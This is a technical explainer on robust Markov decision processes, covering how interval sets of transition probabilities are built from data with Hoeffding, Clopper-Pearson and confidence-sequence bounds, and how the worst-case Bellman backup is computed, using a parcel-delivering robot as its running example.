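# Robust Markov decision processes with confidence-interval transition sets

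## Planning with transition probabilities estimated from data

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a planner who acts repeatedly in a world that responds partly at random. At each step the process is in one of finitely many states $s$. The planner picks an action $a$, the process moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$, and the planner collects a reward $r(s,a,s')$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. Operations researchers have used the model since the 1950s, at first often for managing inventories. It also underlies reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. A *robust* Markov decision process does not assume that the planner knows $P$. It replaces $P$ with a set of candidate functions, and the planner looks for the course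 of action that does best under the least favourable candidate.

The robust version builds on the ordinary one. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action to every state. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes a reward $t$ steps away count for $\gamma^t$ times its face value. The value function of a policy gives the expected discounted total from each starting state, with $r_t$ standing for the reward collected $t$ steps after the start:

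$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots \mid \text{start in } s\,\bigr]$$

To find the best policy, the planner starts from any guess $V$ and repeatedly applies the Bellman backup:

$$V(s)\;\leftarrow\;\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

Each action's score is its immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, and the best score becomes the new value of the current state. Each round multiplies the largest error in $V$ by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge to a single function, and the highest-scoring action in each state is then optimal. Grand-Clément (2026) gives the proof in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

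So far the transition probabilities $P$ have been given, but in most applications they must be estimated, usually by counting. If the records hold $N(s,a)$ trials of action $a$ in state $s$, and $N(s,a,s')$ of them ended in $s'$, the natural estimate is $\hat P(s'\mid s,a)=N(s,a,s')/N(s,a)$. This best single estimate is called the nominal model.

Suppose a robot must deliver a parcel by one of two routes. Arriving on time is worth 10, arriving late is worth 6, and a run that damages the robot is worth 0. Its operators have tried the short route 20 times and the long route 500 times.

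| Route | Runs | On time (10) | Late (6) | Damaged (0) | Nominal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | 17 | 2 | 1 | 9.10 |
| Long | 500 | 350 | 145 | 5 | 8.74 |

The decision ends after one move, so $\gamma$ has no effect and the backup is a weighted average. The short route is worth $0.85\cdot 10+0.10\cdot 6+0.05\cdot 0=9.10$ and the long route is worth $0.70\cdot 10+0.29\cdot 6+0.01\cdot 0=8.74$, so a planner who trusts the nominal model takes the short route. But if one of the short route's 17 punctual runs had ended in damage, that route's value would have been 8.60 and the planner would have taken the long one. The same change in the long route's record would lower its value by only 0.02. One damaged run in 20 is also not good evidence that damage is rare. A route that damages the robot one time in ten would have at most one damaged run in 20 about 39% of the time.

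### Why the nominal optimum disappoints

In matrix form, the value of a fixed policy $\pi$ is $(I-\gamma P^{\pi})^{-1}r^{\pi}$, where $P^{\pi}$ holds the transition probabilities under that policy and $r^{\pi}$ its expected one-step rewards. Because of the inverse, the error in the value is not proportional to the error in $P^{\pi}$, and a small error in $P^{\pi}$ can cause a large one in the value, especially when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

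*Robust Planning with (L)RTDP* (Buffet and Aberdeen, 2005) illustrates the effect with a small planning problem. The planner must reach a goal at the lowest expected cost and may try as often as necessary. One action costs 1 per try and succeeds with a probability known to be exactly 0.3, for an expected total of 3.33. The other costs slightly less per try, and its success probability is most likely 0.3 too but could lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5. Under the most likely model, the second action looks better, with an expected total of 2.90. That total falls to 1.70 if the true probability is 0.5 and rises to 8.90 if it is 0.1. A probability 0.2 lower than estimated therefore raises the total by five times as much as a probability 0.2 higher reduces it. If the planner thought 0.1 and 0.5 equally likely and had to commit to one action, the expected total for the second action would be 5.30.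 Even a risk-neutral planner would then prefer the action with the known probability. Using the average probability to calculate the expected total is a mistake because the total is not linear in that probability.

The other problem is that choosing the action with the highest estimated value tends to overstate what the planner will gain. *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2007) illustrates this with a process that has one state and two actions, both with rewards that average zero. The planner estimates each average from $n$ samples, so each estimate roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/n$, and takes the action with the higher estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, but the larger of the two has an expected value of $1/\sqrt{\pi n}$ if they are independent, or about 0.13 after 20 samples, while the true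 value of either action is zero. Optimisation favours actions whose values happen to be overestimated. These are most likely to be actions with few trials, such as the short route in the robot example, because their estimates vary most.

How much this matters in practice depends on the data. Mannor and colleagues had an unusually large data set, with about 164 million observations from the mailing and purchase histories of 1.72 million customers of a mail-order catalogue firm. They sorted customers into 64 states by how recently and how often they had bought and how much they had spent. In each state, the firm could mail a catalogue or not. They treated the model fitted to all the data as the truth, then split the customers into 250 subsamples of about 657,000 observations and re-estimated the value of the firm's existing policy from each. Under the full-data model, the policy was worth \$28.54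 per customer, averaged over the states. The estimates averaged \$28.65, so the bias was negligible for a fixed policy, but their standard deviation was \$0.97, and 95% of them fell between \$26.59 and \$30.49.

When the researchers instead computed the best policy from about 1.6 million observations, 1% of the data, the value estimated from those observations exceeded the value measured on the remaining data by an average of 6.3% of the true optimum. Even with a fifth of the data, the estimate was 1.6% too high at a discount factor of 0.98, and the chosen policy fell 0.9% short of the best one. These losses are modest, but the problem had only 64 states and two actions, and the researchers had far more data per transition than most planners have.

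Mannor and colleagues correct the overestimate of the chosen policy's value by evaluating the policy on data that were not used to choose it. They offer no remedy for the poor choice of policy itself, and think a general one is unlikely because the data lack the information needed to correct it. Robust planning cannot supply that information either, but it can change how the planner chooses without it, by penalizing actions for which there is little data.

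### Model uncertainty and chance

The robot's operators face two kinds of uncertainty. Even if they knew every probability exactly, they could not say whether tomorrow's run would end in damage, because the outcome depends partly on chance. Many authors call this aleatoric uncertainty. The operators are also unsure what the probabilities are. This is called model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, and it shrinks as the runs accumulate.

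Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004), in *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, call the variation due to chance internal variance and the variation due to model uncertainty parametric variance. Internal variance is how much the returns vary over many runs from the same state, with the model and policy fixed. Parametric variance is how much the *expected* return varies across many nominal models, each built from a fresh data set.

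In the robot example, the two routes have similar variability due to chance but very different estimation error. Under the nominal probabilities, the outcome of a single run has a standard deviation of 2.4 on the short route and 2.0 on the long one. The standard error of the estimated average is 0.54 for the short route and 0.09 for the long one. The short route's advantage of 0.36 is smaller than the standard error of its estimated average.

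Whether chance or model error deserves attention depends on who bears the outcome. The catalogue firm earns its profit from many customers, so chance averages out, but model error remains because it affects every customer's forecast. An investor with one portfolio, another example from the 2007 article, has reason to worry about both. The robust criterion addresses only model uncertainty. It still uses the expected value within each candidate model, so a gamble with well-established odds counts for its average.

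### Uncertainty sets, nature and rectangularity

Instead of relying on $\hat P$, a planner can write down an uncertainty set $\mathcal U$, the set of all transition functions that remain possible in the light of the data. Grand-Clément's introductory case is the set of functions in which every probability lies within some distance $\epsilon$ of its estimate, with the distance adjusted to the number of observations behind each transition. That is an interval set: each transition probability has its own lower and upper bound, and the probabilities out of each state-action pair must still sum to 1. The planner then solves

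$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal U}\;V^{\pi}_{P}(s_0)$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{P}(s_0)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ from the initial state $s_0$ when the transition function is $P$, and its minimum over $P \in \mathcal U$ is the policy's robust value. If $\mathcal U$ contains the true transition function, the policy's true expected return is at least its robust value, because the minimum is taken over a set that includes that function. So if $\mathcal U$ contains the true transition function with probability $1-\delta$ over the random data, the robust value is a lower bound on the true expected return with at least that probability.

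The formula is usually read as a game in which the planner commits to a policy and an imagined opponent, nature, responds with the transition function in $\mathcal U$ that is worst for that policy. Nature is a device for computing a minimum, and using it doesn't require believing that the world is hostile. The result can still depend on the rules of the game, and *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, by Nilim and El Ghaoui, compares two versions. In the first, nature picks the probabilities once and keeps them, which matches the assumption behind estimating them from pooled counts. In the second, nature may pick new probabilities at every step. This extra freedom can make the answer more pessimistic, but step-by-step methods can solve this version. The two answers are the same for discounted problems without a time limit if $\mathcal U$ satisfies a further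 condition.

That condition is rectangularity. An uncertainty set is rectangular if nature's choice at one state-action pair does not restrict its choice at another, so that the whole set is a product of separate pieces:

$$\mathcal U=\prod_{(s,a)}\mathcal U_{s,a}$$

Interval sets are (s,a)-rectangular, meaning that the transition probabilities for each state-action pair can vary independently of those for other pairs. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) gives a small counterexample in which the probability attached to one action must be exactly twice the probability attached to another, so if the smaller is 0.3, the larger must be 0.6. A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, allows such links between the actions available in one state but not between states.

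Rectangularity makes planning tractable because the planner can look for the worst probabilities one state-action pair at a time and carry the result through the backup. Without such structure, even computing the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known method has a running time that stays manageable as the problem grows. Grand-Clément proves the NP-hardness by showing that the calculation would also determine whether a network contains a closed tour through all its nodes, a classic hard problem.

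However, a rectangular set can include models that the planner has good reason to rule out. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a start state offers two actions. One leads to a good state with probability $p$ and to a bad state otherwise, and the other has these probabilities swapped. Each visit to the good state gives a reward of 1, and both states lead back to the start. Nature may set $p$ to 0 or to 1, and must then keep it. A planner without memory can do no better than toss a coin every time, which guarantees a discounted return of 2.37 at $\gamma=0.9$. A planner with memory can toss a coin once, see where the action leads, and from then on take whichever action reaches the good state, which guarantees 4.29. If the set is made rectangular by letting nature choose separately for each action, both actions can lead to the bad state forever, and the robust value drops to zero. The rectangular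 set discards the knowledge that one of the two actions must lead to the good state. Buffet and Aberdeen accept this loss because it errs on the side of caution, since the larger set only gives the opponent more models to choose from.

### Where the approach came from

The problem is nearly as old as the field. Silver studied it in a 1963 MIT technical report, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*. In *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (1973), Satia and Lave presented both a game formulation, solved for the worst and best cases, and a Bayesian formulation, in which the planner holds a probability distribution over the unknown model. *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* (1994) used a finite list of linear inequalities to describe the possible probabilities for each state and action,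 and recommended that form for confidence limits derived from statistics.

Intervals entered AI research through work on shrinking problems with too many states to solve. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (Dean, Givan and Leach, 1997) merged states that behaved almost alike and recorded, for each merged block, the lowest and highest probability of moving to every other block. It called the result a bounded-parameter Markov decision process. The width of each interval came from differences among the merged states and did not depend on sample size. A companion report, *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Givan, Leach and Dean, 1997), presented the same object as a general model of uncertain parameters, and the journal version, *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), gave algorithms for both a pessimistic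 and an optimistic criterion.

The general theory of robust dynamic programming took its present form in 2005, in separate work by Garud Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui (*Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices*). Nilim and El Ghaoui preferred to bound how far the whole next-state distribution may stray from the observed frequencies, rather than use intervals, and showed that this requires little more computation than ordinary planning. In their earlier conference paper, they wrote that interval matrices could be "very poor representations of statistical uncertainty" that lead to very conservative policies.

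That preference also holds in one family of alternatives to interval sets, which keeps worst-case planning but bounds whole distributions, or parameters that several transitions share. Planners using a percentile criterion no longer require a set to contain the true model, and instead maximise the expected return that a policy reaches with probability $1-\delta$ over the plausible models. Bayesians following Satia and Lave maximise the average return over those models, so they must specify in advance how plausible each one is. Others apply a risk measure to the return itself, such as conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst fraction of outcomes. This penalises random variation in an action's outcomes even when their probabilities are known.

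## Building the interval set from a nominal model and a confidence level

The planner can compute the bounds of an interval set from the counts used to estimate the nominal model. The robot example has six probabilities to bound, three for each route. Suppose the operators choose δ = 0.05, so they want the whole set to contain the true transition function with probability at least 95%.

The true transition probabilities are fixed, but another 520 runs would produce different counts and therefore different intervals. If the operators repeated the whole process many times, at least 95% of the resulting sets would contain the true function. This guarantee requires no prior distribution over models, whereas a Bayesian credible interval does.

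### From counts to bounds

The planner starts from the observed frequencies, such as 1/20 = 0.05 for damage on the short route, and divides the error probability δ among the uncertain transitions. If $n$ transitions get equal shares, each share is $\eta=\delta/n$, which here is 0.05/6, or about 0.0083. If each interval misses the true probability with probability at most η, then by the union bound the probability that at least one misses is at most $n\eta=\delta$. The bound holds even when the errors are related, as they must be for outcomes of the same route because their frequencies sum to 1. The shares can be unequal as long as they add up to at most δ.

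Some transitions need no share of the allowed error probability. If an action has only one possible successor, that successor has probability 1. If it has two, an interval for one probability gives the interval for the other, and either both intervals contain the true probabilities or neither does. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) point out in *What Are the Odds?* that this does not extend to three successors. Two probabilities known to within $h$ determine the third only to within $2h$.

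The simplest way to turn a share η into an interval is an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. If $\hat p$ is the frequency of an outcome in $N$ independent trials and $p$ is its true probability, then

$$\Pr\bigl(|\hat p-p|\ge h\bigr)\;\le\;2e^{-2Nh^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to η and solving for $h$ gives the half-width of the interval:

$$h=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{2N}}$$

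For the robot, ln(2/η) is 5.48, so $h$ is 0.370 on the short route, with 20 runs, and 0.074 on the long route, with 500. The interval for damage on the short route is therefore 0.05 ± 0.37, which the planner clips to [0, 0.42] because probabilities cannot be negative.

The last step is to require the probabilities out of each state-action pair to sum to 1. If $\ell(s')$ and $u(s')$ are the clipped bounds for successor $s'$, the uncertainty set for one pair is

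$$\mathcal U_{s,a}=\Bigl\{\,p:\ \ell(s')\le p(s')\le u(s')\ \text{for all } s',\ \ \sum_{s'}p(s')=1\Bigr\}$$

This set is never empty, because the observed frequencies belong to it. Requiring the probabilities to sum to one rules out many combinations that the separate intervals would allow. On the short route, lateness could have a probability of up to 0.47 and damage up to 0.42, but punctuality has a probability of at least 0.48, so lateness and damage can total at most 0.52. If damage has a probability of 0.42, lateness can have a probability of at most 0.10.

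Because the probabilities must sum to 1, part of an interval can also be unreachable. Lecture slides from PRISM, a program for verifying probabilistic models, give an example with two outcomes, whose intervals are [0.1, 0.4] and [0.5, 0.8]. The first probability cannot be 0.1, because the second would then have to be 0.9, which is above its upper bound. The planner can trim the intervals to [0.2, 0.4] and [0.6, 0.8] without changing the set of allowed distributions.

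An easy mistake in this construction is to divide the width of the interval, instead of the error probability, by the number of transitions. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, a 2022 preprint by Suilen, Parker and colleagues, appears to print the formula this way, while the PRISM slides, which cite the same work, divide the error probability. For the short route, the misprinted formula would give a half-width of 0.05 instead of 0.37, with no guarantee that the set contains the true function 95% of the time. Suilen and colleagues have also released a version with an unspecified small fix, so that version is the one to check before using the formula.

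The other mistake concerns the centre of the interval. Some planners take their nominal model from a prior distribution combined with the counts. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard prior for a list of probabilities that sum to 1. If the prior gives outcome $i$ a weight $\alpha_i$ and the data contain $k_i$ cases of it, the most probable value for $m$ outcomes is

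$$\tilde p_i=\frac{k_i+\alpha_i-1}{N+\sum_j\alpha_j-m}$$

With every weight equal to 1, this estimate is the observed frequency. Suilen and colleagues use a weight of 10 in their experiments, which would raise the short route's estimated damage probability from 0.05 to 0.21. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the distance from the true probability to the observed frequency, not to this estimate. To keep the guarantee, the planner has to centre the interval on the observed frequency or widen it by the amount of the shift.

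### How width depends on data and confidence

The half-width is inversely proportional to $\sqrt{N}$, so halving it on the short route would take 80 runs instead of 20, and reducing it to a tenth would take 2,000.

Raising the confidence level affects the intervals much less, because η enters only through a logarithm. If the operators reduced δ from 0.05 to 0.005, the short route's half-width would rise from 0.370 to 0.441, a 19% increase. Adding transitions has a similarly mild effect. With six million uncertain transitions instead of six, the intervals would be 88% wider for the same number of trials per action. The larger problem for big models is that they spread a given number of trials over many more state-action pairs.

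Planners can therefore use very high confidence levels without widening the intervals much. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) uses an error probability of 0.0001 for each interval model it learns. One of its test problems, a drone flying between obstacles, has 86,912 transitions. Even if all of them were uncertain and the error probability were split equally among them, Hoeffding's formula would make the intervals only 2.4 times as wide as the interval for a single transition at 95% confidence.

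In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) show how more data tightens a bound computed from an interval set. They study how a recorded episode would have gone if the agent had acted differently, and use the intervals to allow for errors in the estimated transition probabilities. In a small navigation task, the exact probabilities would have given an average lower bound of 249 on the value of a good policy. Intervals learned from simulated episodes gave a lower bound of 183 with 10,000 episodes, 228 with 100,000 and 241 with a million. The gap due to estimation fell from 66 to 21 to 8. The first tenfold increase in data reduced it by a factor of 3.1, almost exactly the square root of ten, and the second by about 2.6.

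### Tighter intervals from the same counts

Hoeffding's inequality applies to any bounded random quantity, so it does not use the fact that each trial either produces the outcome or does not. The resulting intervals are wider than necessary, especially for rare outcomes. If the short route's true damage probability is 0.05, the observed frequency can miss it by more than 0.37 only if at least nine of 20 runs end in damage. The probability of that is about 2 in 10 million, far below the 0.8% the operators were prepared to accept.

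The Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, uses the exact binomial distribution instead. Let $X$ be the number of times an outcome occurs in $N$ trials, and suppose it occurred $k$ times in the data. The bounds $\ell$ and $u$ solve

$$\Pr(X\ge k\mid p=\ell)=\frac{\eta}{2},\qquad \Pr(X\le k\mid p=u)=\frac{\eta}{2}$$

with $\ell=0$ if $k=0$ and $u=1$ if $k=N$. The upper bound is thus the largest probability at which so few cases would still be reasonably likely. For damage on the short route it is about 0.32. At that value, the chance of seeing at most one damaged run in 20 has fallen to η/2, or 0.42%.

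| Route and outcome | Frequency | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, on time | 0.85 | 0.48 to 1 | 0.54 to 0.98 |
| Short, late | 0.10 | 0 to 0.47 | 0.005 to 0.39 |
| Short, damaged | 0.05 | 0 to 0.42 | 0.0002 to 0.32 |
| Long, on time | 0.70 | 0.63 to 0.77 | 0.64 to 0.75 |
| Long, late | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.36 | 0.24 to 0.35 |
| Long, damaged | 0.01 | 0 to 0.084 | 0.002 to 0.029 |

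Hoeffding's formula and the Clopper–Pearson method give similar intervals for lateness on the long route but very different ones for damage. If the frequency of damage stayed at 0.01, the operators would need nearly 8,000 runs of the long route to get the same upper bound from Hoeffding's formula that Clopper–Pearson gives after 500.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, which statisticians often call exact, contains the true $p$ more often than the confidence level requires for many values of $p$. Several popular intervals are narrower because their coverage falls below the confidence level for some $p$. The Wald interval, the textbook formula based on the normal distribution, has zero width when an outcome has never occurred, so after 20 runs without damage it would imply that damage was impossible. Meggendorfer and colleagues rule out methods whose coverage can fall short. They recommend either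 Clopper–Pearson or the Wilson score interval with a continuity correction, a better normal approximation that they also list as valid for every $p$.

They measured how much these choices matter on a Mars rover model and on standard benchmark models, mostly of communication protocols. Their baseline was the usual method of splitting δ equally over all transitions and applying Hoeffding's inequality to each. They first calculated how many samples each method would need to estimate every transition probability to a given precision. The baseline needed on average 1.28 times as many samples as Clopper–Pearson and 1.29 times as many as Wilson. These figures are for the least favourable frequency, one half, so they understate the gain for rare outcomes.

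Other savings depend on the structure of the model. Estimating only one of two successors reduced the number of samples by an average factor of 1.05. Replacing the union bound across state-action pairs with a calculation that uses their independence gave a factor of 1.01. The best general improvement was to estimate the probability of some two-step sequences directly instead of each step separately, which gave an average factor of 1.23. All the general improvements together gave a factor of 1.75.

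Meggendorfer and colleagues achieved much larger savings by identifying which probabilities affect the planner's goal. For example, if one action in a state is certain to reach the goal, the planner can ignore the transition probabilities of the other actions there. Using such facts raised the average factor to 91, with a range of 1.6 to 1,579.

In a second test, they ran the baseline on a fixed set of samples and recorded how precisely it bounded the probability of reaching the goal. They then found how few of those samples the improved method needed to match that precision. For a model of Zeroconf, a protocol by which devices choose their own network addresses, it needed 112 of 8,880 samples. For a model of the Firewire protocol with a deadline, it needed 24,732 of 56,160. In six of nine problems, it needed at most a tenth of the data. A better interval formula is worth using because it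 adds almost no work, but knowing which transitions matter can save far more data.

### One radius for each state-action pair

Before clipping, Hoeffding's half-width depends on the number of trials but not on the frequency of the outcome. All transitions from one state-action pair therefore have the same half-width, and the planner can describe the whole set with a single radius $r_{s,a}$:

$$\mathcal U_{s,a}=\Bigl\{\,p:\ \max_{s'}\bigl|p(s')-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\bigr|\le r_{s,a},\ \ p(s')\ge 0,\ \ \sum_{s'}p(s')=1\Bigr\}$$

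This set is an L-infinity ball around the nominal model, because it limits the largest deviation of any one probability. Limiting the sum of the absolute deviations, or how unlikely a model makes the data, gives sets of other shapes. Clopper–Pearson intervals do not form an L-infinity ball, because their widths vary with the observed frequency and they are not symmetric around it.

A planner can also choose the radius by judgement. A small robot-navigation example in the PRISM slides lets some probabilities vary by 0.04 and others by 0.01. Such radii help show how large an error a plan can tolerate, and they may be the only option when a model comes from an expert rather than from counts. But they carry no confidence level, and the same radius can give very different guarantees for different actions. If the robot's operators allowed every probability to vary by 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality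 would limit the chance of a larger error to 0.01% per transition on the long route, but on the short route the limit would be above 100% and so would guarantee nothing.

### Transitions that nobody has observed

If an action was never tried in some state, there is no observed frequency to build an interval around. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) gives every transition from such a pair the interval [0, 1], so nature may send the agent to the worst state in the model. This interval is right if the planner has no other information, and it makes untried actions very unattractive.

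A more common difficulty is that the agent has tried the action but never reached a particular successor. The observed frequency is then zero, but the upper bound is still positive. With the robot's value of η, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound for an outcome that never occurred is 0.24 after 20 runs and 0.011 after 500.

Even when each such bound is small, together they can matter in a large model. Suppose the robot's model had 1,000 states and two actions, and its operators could not rule out any successor. They would have to divide δ among two million transitions. In a row with 500 trials, like the long route's, every state the robot had never reached would have an upper bound of about 0.036. Nature could raise several of these states to their upper bounds at once, moving more than a fifth of the total probability to the worst unseen states. Only the lower bounds on the observed outcomes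 would stop it from moving more.

The usual remedy is to assume that the planner knows the support, the list of successors with positive probability. The planner then fixes all other transitions at zero and allocates no error probability to them. This may be reasonable for a robot on a mapped floor, because it cannot jump from one room to another. But if the list omits a possible successor, the true transition function lies outside the interval set, however much data the planner has.

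A weaker assumption is that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability $p_{\min}$. An action can then have at most $1/p_{\min}$ successors. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) uses this bound to limit the number of transitions that could still be missing, and divides part of the error probability among them. If $p_{\min}$ is 0.01, for example, each of the robot's routes has at most 100 possible outcomes. An outcome with probability 0.01 has an 82% chance of not appearing in 20 runs. To limit the total error probability from missing outcomes to 0.025 across both routes, the operators would need about 900 runs of each.

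Another test uses the intervals themselves. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, add up the lower bounds of the successors seen so far. Once the sum exceeds $1-p_{\min}$, the remaining probability is less than $p_{\min}$, which is too small for another successor. This can take a lot of data. After 500 runs, the Clopper–Pearson lower bounds for the long route add up to only 0.88, below the required 0.99.

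How much an overlooked transition matters depends on the planner's objective. With discounted rewards, a transition with a tiny probability usually has little effect, but it can determine the result when the goal is to reach some state with no time limit. Kueffner and colleagues give the example of tossing a coin until it lands heads. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads has any positive probability and 0 otherwise. No finite run of tails can show which is the case, so no general guarantee is possible for such goals without a known support or a minimum probability.

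An interval that includes zero creates the same problem even for known transitions, since nature can remove the transition. Many planners therefore give every lower bound a small positive floor. Lally and colleagues use 0.01 in most of their test problems and 0.0001 in a model of sepsis treatment whose rarest transition has about that probability. A floor is an assumption about the true probabilities. On the robot's long route, a floor of 0.01 would exclude every damage probability below the observed frequency. For discounted rewards, the planner doesn't need a floor.

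### When the planner looks at the data more than once

Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson intervals are valid when the number of trials does not depend on the results. Many planners instead gather some data, build the intervals, find them too wide and gather more. The robot's operators might also have stopped using the short route as soon as it damaged the robot, which would make the number of runs depend on the results.

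Each time the planner recomputes the interval from more data, the interval has another chance to miss the true probability. If the planner checks after 100 trials and again after 200, using the full η both times, the probability that at least one interval is wrong can exceed η. Kueffner and colleagues prove that if η is small enough and sampling never stops, then for some true probabilities the usual intervals, including Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson, are certain to exclude the true value at some point. This happens because the random fluctuations of a frequency shrink slightly more slowly than the interval does. A planner who stops when the result looks good may stop when the interval is wrong.

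They found this error in the proofs of most earlier methods that alternate between sampling and planning, including Suilen and colleagues' method. They could not find a case in which the programs based on Hoeffding's inequality failed reliably, because those intervals are so wide. But switching to tighter intervals removes some of this accidental protection, and earlier statistical work had shown that repeated use of Clopper–Pearson intervals can fail.

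One solution is to divide the error probability over time as well as over transitions. The $i$-th inspection might receive a share of $6/(\pi^2 i^2)$, since these shares add up to 1. The first inspection gets 61% of the error probability and the tenth gets 0.6%. This is valid but makes the intervals wider than necessary, because the union bound ignores that successive intervals are based on mostly the same data.

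A confidence sequence avoids this waste. It is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \ldots$, one after each trial, that are all correct together with probability at least $1-\eta$:

$$\Pr\bigl(p\in C_t\ \text{for every } t\bigr)\ge 1-\eta$$

The planner may then look as often as it likes and stop whenever it likes. Kueffner and colleagues build one version by comparing each candidate value $q$ with a mixture of all possible values. If the outcome has occurred $k$ times in $t$ trials, the comparison is

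$$M_t(q)=\frac{\int_0^1 u^k(1-u)^{t-k}\,du}{q^k(1-q)^{t-k}}$$

The numerator is the probability of the observed sequence if every value of $p$ were equally likely beforehand, and the denominator is its probability if $p=q$. The ratio starts at 1, and if $q$ is the true value, its expected value stays at 1 after every trial. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the ratio for the true value *ever* reaches $1/\eta$ is at most $\eta$. The planner can therefore discard every $q$ whose ratio exceeds $1/\eta$, and will discard the true one with probability at most $\eta$.

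For the probability of damage on the robot's short route, this method gives an upper bound of 0.41. This is higher than Clopper–Pearson's 0.32 because the method allows sampling to stop at any time, but it is still slightly below Hoeffding's 0.42, which is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. On the long route, the upper bounds are 0.042 for this method, 0.029 for Clopper–Pearson and 0.084 for Hoeffding.

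Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on a range of benchmark models. The task was to bound the probability of reaching a goal at a chosen confidence level, such as 90%. They ran each method ten times on each model and counted the samples it needed. Averaged over all the models, their best method needed 1.3 times as many samples as whichever method did best on that model. The only earlier method they consider sound, from 2019, needed 50 times as many, even after they had corrected an error in its code and given it better statistics. The confidence sequences explain only part of this difference, because the new program also updates its plan after every sample instead of in large batches, and the best version bounds an action's expected next value directly rather than each transition probability.

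### When the transition probabilities change

All the intervals so far assume that the true probabilities stay the same while the data accumulate. If the floor on the short route becomes slippery, old runs no longer describe the route, and an interval based on all of them will be narrow and miss the true probability.

Suilen and colleagues offer an alternative that can recover from such changes. Every transition has a current interval $[\ell,u]$ and a strength $n$, which is the number of past observations that the interval counts for. After $N$ new trials with $k$ occurrences of the outcome, the new bounds are

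$$\ell'=\frac{n\ell+k}{n+N},\qquad u'=\frac{nu+k}{n+N}$$

These are linearly updating intervals. The planner keeps two values of $n$ and uses the larger one when the new frequencies lie within the old bounds. When frequencies fall below the old lower bounds, it uses the smaller one to compute the new lower bounds, and it does the same for the upper bounds when frequencies rise above them. Old data then count for less and the interval can move. Suppose the old interval is [0.1, 0.3], with strengths of 5 and 10, and the outcome occurs in four of five new trials. If the data conflict only with the upper bounds, the new interval is [0.33, 0.55], which does not overlap with the old one. Suilen and colleagues also cap the strength so that old observations never outweigh new ones by too much.

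However, these intervals have no confidence level, as Meggendorfer and colleagues note. Without an upper limit on the strength, the interval's width shrinks as $1/N$, while the typical error of a frequency shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$. With enough data, the interval becomes narrower than the error it should allow for. Suilen and colleagues use an initial interval of [0.0001, 0.9999] and strengths of 5 and 10, which would give an interval of [0.686, 0.706] for punctuality from the long route's 500 runs. If the true probability is 0.70, such an interval contains it only about a third of the time.

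The method nevertheless did well in their experiments, which covered six problems, including a grid world, a betting game and aircraft collision avoidance, with 100 repetitions each. They compared it with Hoeffding intervals, with a planner that treated its point estimates as exact, and with UCRL2, an established learning algorithm. Linearly updating intervals led to an optimal policy first in every problem, although Hoeffding intervals were about as fast in two of them. The computed worst-case value was usually, but not always, below what the policy achieved.

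Suilen and colleagues then tested how the methods handle a change in the transition probabilities. They used a chain of states in which each action either moves the agent forward or sends it back to the start, and swapped the probabilities after 100 to 100,000 episodes so that the opposite action became best. Only linearly updating intervals reached an optimal policy both before and after the swap, and they adapted faster with a lower ceiling on the strength. Suilen and colleagues left Hoeffding intervals out of this test because the Hoeffding guarantee is meaningless once the probabilities change.

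## The worst-case Bellman backup and the risk aversion it produces

Once the planner has an interval set, it can run the Bellman backup with one change: each action's expected value becomes the lowest expected value that the intervals allow. The best robust value from each state then satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal U_{s,a}}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

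The planner chooses the action to maximize value, and nature chooses the transition probabilities to minimize it. Because an interval set is rectangular, nature solves a separate small problem for each state-action pair. Let $x(s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')$ be the total value of moving to $s'$, which is fixed during a single backup. Nature chooses the probabilities that minimize the average of $x$ while respecting the bounds and summing to 1.

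### Finding the worst probabilities by sorting

This is a linear program, but a short procedure solves it without a general solver:

1. Sort the successors by $x$, from worst to best.
2. Give every successor its lower bound. This leaves a spare probability of $B=1-\sum_{s'}\ell(s')$.
3. Go through the sorted list and raise each successor to its upper bound, until the spare probability runs out.

The last successor to receive extra probability may end up between its bounds, and all the better ones stay at their lower bounds. No other allowed distribution gives the planner a lower average value. If some successor were below its upper bound while a better one was above its lower bound, moving a little probability from the better to the worse would lower the average.

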